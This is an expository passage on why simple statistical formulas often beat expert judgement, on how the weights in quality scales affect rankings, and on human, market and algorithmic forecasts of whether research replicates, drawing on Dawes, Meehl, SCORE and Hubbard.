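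Dawes's finding seems to contradict what happened with trial quality scales, where different weights reversed the ranking. Both results follow from the same formula. Suppose that *X* and *Y* are two features on a common scale and that *r* is the correlation between them. One score counts *Y* double and the other counts *X* double. The correlation between the two scores is

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

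Suppose two scores combine the same two standardized measures, but one gives double weight to the first measure and the other gives double weight to the second. If the correlation between the measures, *r*, is 0.5, the two scores correlate 0.93, so the choice of weights hardly matters. If *r* is 0, the scores correlate 0.80, and if *r* is −0.8, they do not correlate at all. Students with high test scores tend to have high grades too, so almost any sensible weights will pick out much the same people. But when one trial has concealment without blinding and another has blinding without concealment, which one scores higher depends on the weights.

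### Why crude formulas win

Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated the disease's overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did.

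Inconsistency explains part of this. An expert who is tired, or who has just seen a striking case, may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, but a formula always gives the same answer. The cost of inconsistency is easy to calculate if the variation is random:

actual correlation = correlation if perfectly consistent × √reliability

Suppose an admissions officer's way of judging files would correlate 0.50 with students' results if she applied it with perfect consistency. If her ratings of the same files a month apart correlate 0.64, her actual judgements will correlate 0.50 × √0.64, or 0.40, with those results.

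Researchers have tested this explanation by building formulas that each copy a particular judge. They find the weights that best reproduce the judge's past verdicts, then apply those weights to every case. Such copies beat 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists while using no information the psychologists lacked. But consistency in applying the experts' weights can't be the whole explanation, because Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan found that random weights did about as well as long as each kept its original direction. The experts mainly contributed by knowing which facts mattered and whether each was a good or a bad sign.

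The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making important predictions should sometimes replace their own judgement with "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve". They add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

### The broken leg

Meehl also explained when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is easy to verify and almost settles the question.

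Experts tend to see too many cases as exceptions to a statistical rule. In 1984 Leli and Filskov tested a rule for detecting progressive brain damage from intelligence test results. The rule was right in 83 percent of new cases, and experienced clinicians were right in 58 percent. When the clinicians could also see the rule's answer, they improved to 75 percent, which was still worse than if they had always followed the rule.

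A reviewer who learns that a trial's investigators invented their patients should reject the trial, whatever its quality score. A feeling that the results are too good to be true is only a reason to look for such decisive evidence.

### Marking forecasts about research

Judgements about evidence can rarely be checked against an outcome. Forecasts about replication are an exception, because a replication tests a published claim on new data and shows whether the forecast was right. The largest test of such forecasts is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA began funding in 2019. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. They tried to replicate 274 of the claims. According to *Investigating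 the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of these, or 55 percent, again gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

Two teams collected human forecasts of whether claims would replicate. Replication Markets had participants trade contracts that paid out if a claim replicated, and treated the price as the probability that it would. The repliCATS project had groups make estimates, discuss them and revise them, and then combined the answers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that the markets typically predicted 73 percent of claims correctly and the groups 68 percent. The Center for Open Science's announcement gave 76 and 78 percent, the highest figures in the two methods' ranges. The researchers could check only 37 claims, so the 73 percent figure has a confidence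 interval from about 57 to 85 percent.

They also calculated the AUC, the same kind of measure as the C index in Gartlehner and colleagues' test of GRADE. The AUC was 0.76 for both methods, while the C index was 0.56 to 0.58 for the GRADE-style ratings. Guessing would score 0.50 on either measure. The two tests are too different to show that markets judge evidence better than GRADE, but a forecast about one claim has a clearer meaning than a grade.

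Forecasters usually overestimate how many findings will replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict whether classic findings in psychology would replicate. The markets implied that 70 percent would and a survey 65 percent, but only 57 percent did. Market prices correlated 0.43 with the outcomes (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and survey answers 0.26 (−0.12 to 0.58). Earlier projects, when pooled, had higher correlations (0.58 and 0.56) and a similar bias of 12 to 14 percentage points. Researchers can measure a bias this steady and subtract it from later forecasts.

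Forecasters may not need to be experts. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate, and were right 59 percent of the time. When the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was, they were right 67 percent of the time. The number improved their judgement because it gave them information that the description of the finding did not.

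### How the algorithms did

An early attempt to automate the forecasts looked promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained a model on earlier replications, using simple features such as sample size and the size of the original effect. The model correctly predicted whether the result would replicate in 71 percent of 21 new studies, about as often as prediction markets in which researchers traded.

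SCORE's three automated systems did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". Because the teams had few replication results to train on, they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say, so even a perfect system would have reproduced the experts' mistakes.

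*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) also tested markets in which people and trading programs bet together, using 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. These mixed markets matched or beat the programs alone in most fields, but the programs alone were a weak baseline. According to a review on PREreview, the programs gave every claim a probability between about 0.62 and 0.76, so they predicted that all 30 would replicate.

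The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. It marked the entries with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. A team that knows nothing can score 0.25 by forecasting 0.5 every time.

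None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25. The organisers then released the outcomes for training, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the best model from each of fifteen teams beat 0.25 in the second round. The third round, whose results came out in August 2026, used 41 claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, and only eight of fifteen teams beat 0.25. The forecasts were still informative. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 61 percent of the claims that teams rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 29 percent of those in the bottom fifth. But the claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than forecast. These figures also use each team's best model, so they overstate how well the teams did.

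The table compares the main results, with the competition's accuracy figures from *Predicting Replicability Challenge*:

| Forecaster | Claims checked | Correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 37 | 73% | 0.76 |
| repliCATS groups | 37 | 68% | 0.76 |
| Model by Altmejd and colleagues | 21 | 71% | 0.73 |
| Competition, round 1 (median team) | 132 | 51% | 0.53 |
| Competition, round 2 (median team) | 130 | 63% | 0.66 |

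Language models can now forecast the size of an effect before anyone has published it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of experiments whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. Across 862 effects in 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. The models' forecast ranges were also wider for effects that were harder to predict.

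Vivalt did not ask human experts the same questions, so the study does not show whether they would have forecast more accurately. Forecasting a study's result also differs from judging whether the result is true. If a trial's design exaggerates the benefit, an accurate forecast will include the exaggeration.

### Which outcome should count

The replication rate depends on how success is defined. The SCORE researchers used thirteen definitions, and the rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. A forecaster who is well calibrated by one definition could therefore be far too optimistic by another.

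Replication also doesn't cover everything that makes research credible. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compares it with reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the original data. Education had the highest estimated replication rate of any field (63 percent) but the lowest reproducibility (25 percent), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43 percent) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70 percent). These estimates have wide confidence intervals. Anyone who combined the two measures into one credibility score would also have to decide how much weight to give each. Economics scores higher with equal weights, and education scores higher if replication gets more than about 70 percent of the weight.

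### Hubbard's argument

The management consultant Douglas Hubbard made the general case for measuring in *How to Measure Anything* (2007). He holds that people call things unmeasurable because they think a measurement has to be exact. By his definition, it only has to reduce uncertainty. He argues that anything that matters must have observable effects, and that anything observable can be observed in greater or smaller amounts.

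A small sample can reduce uncertainty a great deal. Suppose that a manager wants to know how many hours a week her staff typically lose to meetings, and asks five of them at random. Each has an even chance of being above the median for the whole staff. The median falls outside the range of the five answers only if all five are above it or all five are below it, so the probability that it lies inside the range is

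1 − 2 × (½)⁵ = 93.75 percent

This is a good answer to anyone who stops at Yankelovich's first step and measures only what is easy. It doesn't justify the second step, because Hubbard wants a range based on observations, not an arbitrary number. He also criticises scoring methods that add up points on made-up scales, and complains that organisations put most effort into measuring what matters least to their decisions.

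But measuring something well does not settle how much it should count. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping attackers and opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The politicians could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed weighting the three factors equally. The bullet with the best score stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

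From the measurements alone, the city could rule out all but eight bullets, because each of the others was worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm. Choosing among the eight required deciding how much stopping power mattered relative to harm. The two kinds of harm turned out to be almost the same thing, so weighting the three ratings equally gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. That may have been the right balance, but ballistics tests could not show whether it was.

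### How far this applies to graded evidence

The formulas that beat clinicians predicted outcomes that could be checked, such as a student's grades or a parolee's record. Someone used the results to set the weights or to confirm that equal weights worked. The setting was also stable enough that old cases were a guide to new ones. These conditions seemed to matter in the replication competition, where forecasts improved after the teams had seen the first outcomes and became less reliable when the claims came from a new field, although with only 41 claims some of that may be chance.

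Grading medical evidence only partly meets the conditions. Later trials provide an imperfect outcome to check the grades against, because they may take years and share the flaws of the earlier ones. Reviewers seldom learn whether the results they graded held up. The setting also varies. For example, poor concealment matters for a patient's report of pain but hardly at all for a count of deaths.

Dawes was willing to use equal weights even without a measured outcome to check them against. He argued that an admissions committee can add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation even though nobody will know for twenty years whether an applicant has had a fulfilling career. A designer of quality scales could say the same about trials. But equal weights are robust to errors in the size of a weight, not in its sign, so the argument requires each item to point in a known direction. When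 Balk and colleagues tested 24 features of trials, the few associations they found did not all run the same way.

When these conditions fail, unaided experts do not necessarily do better than a formula. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it too can be trusted only where the environment is regular and people have had the chance to learn from feedback. If reviewers never find out which trials were misleading, their judgement has no more chance to improve than a formula has, and it is less consistent.
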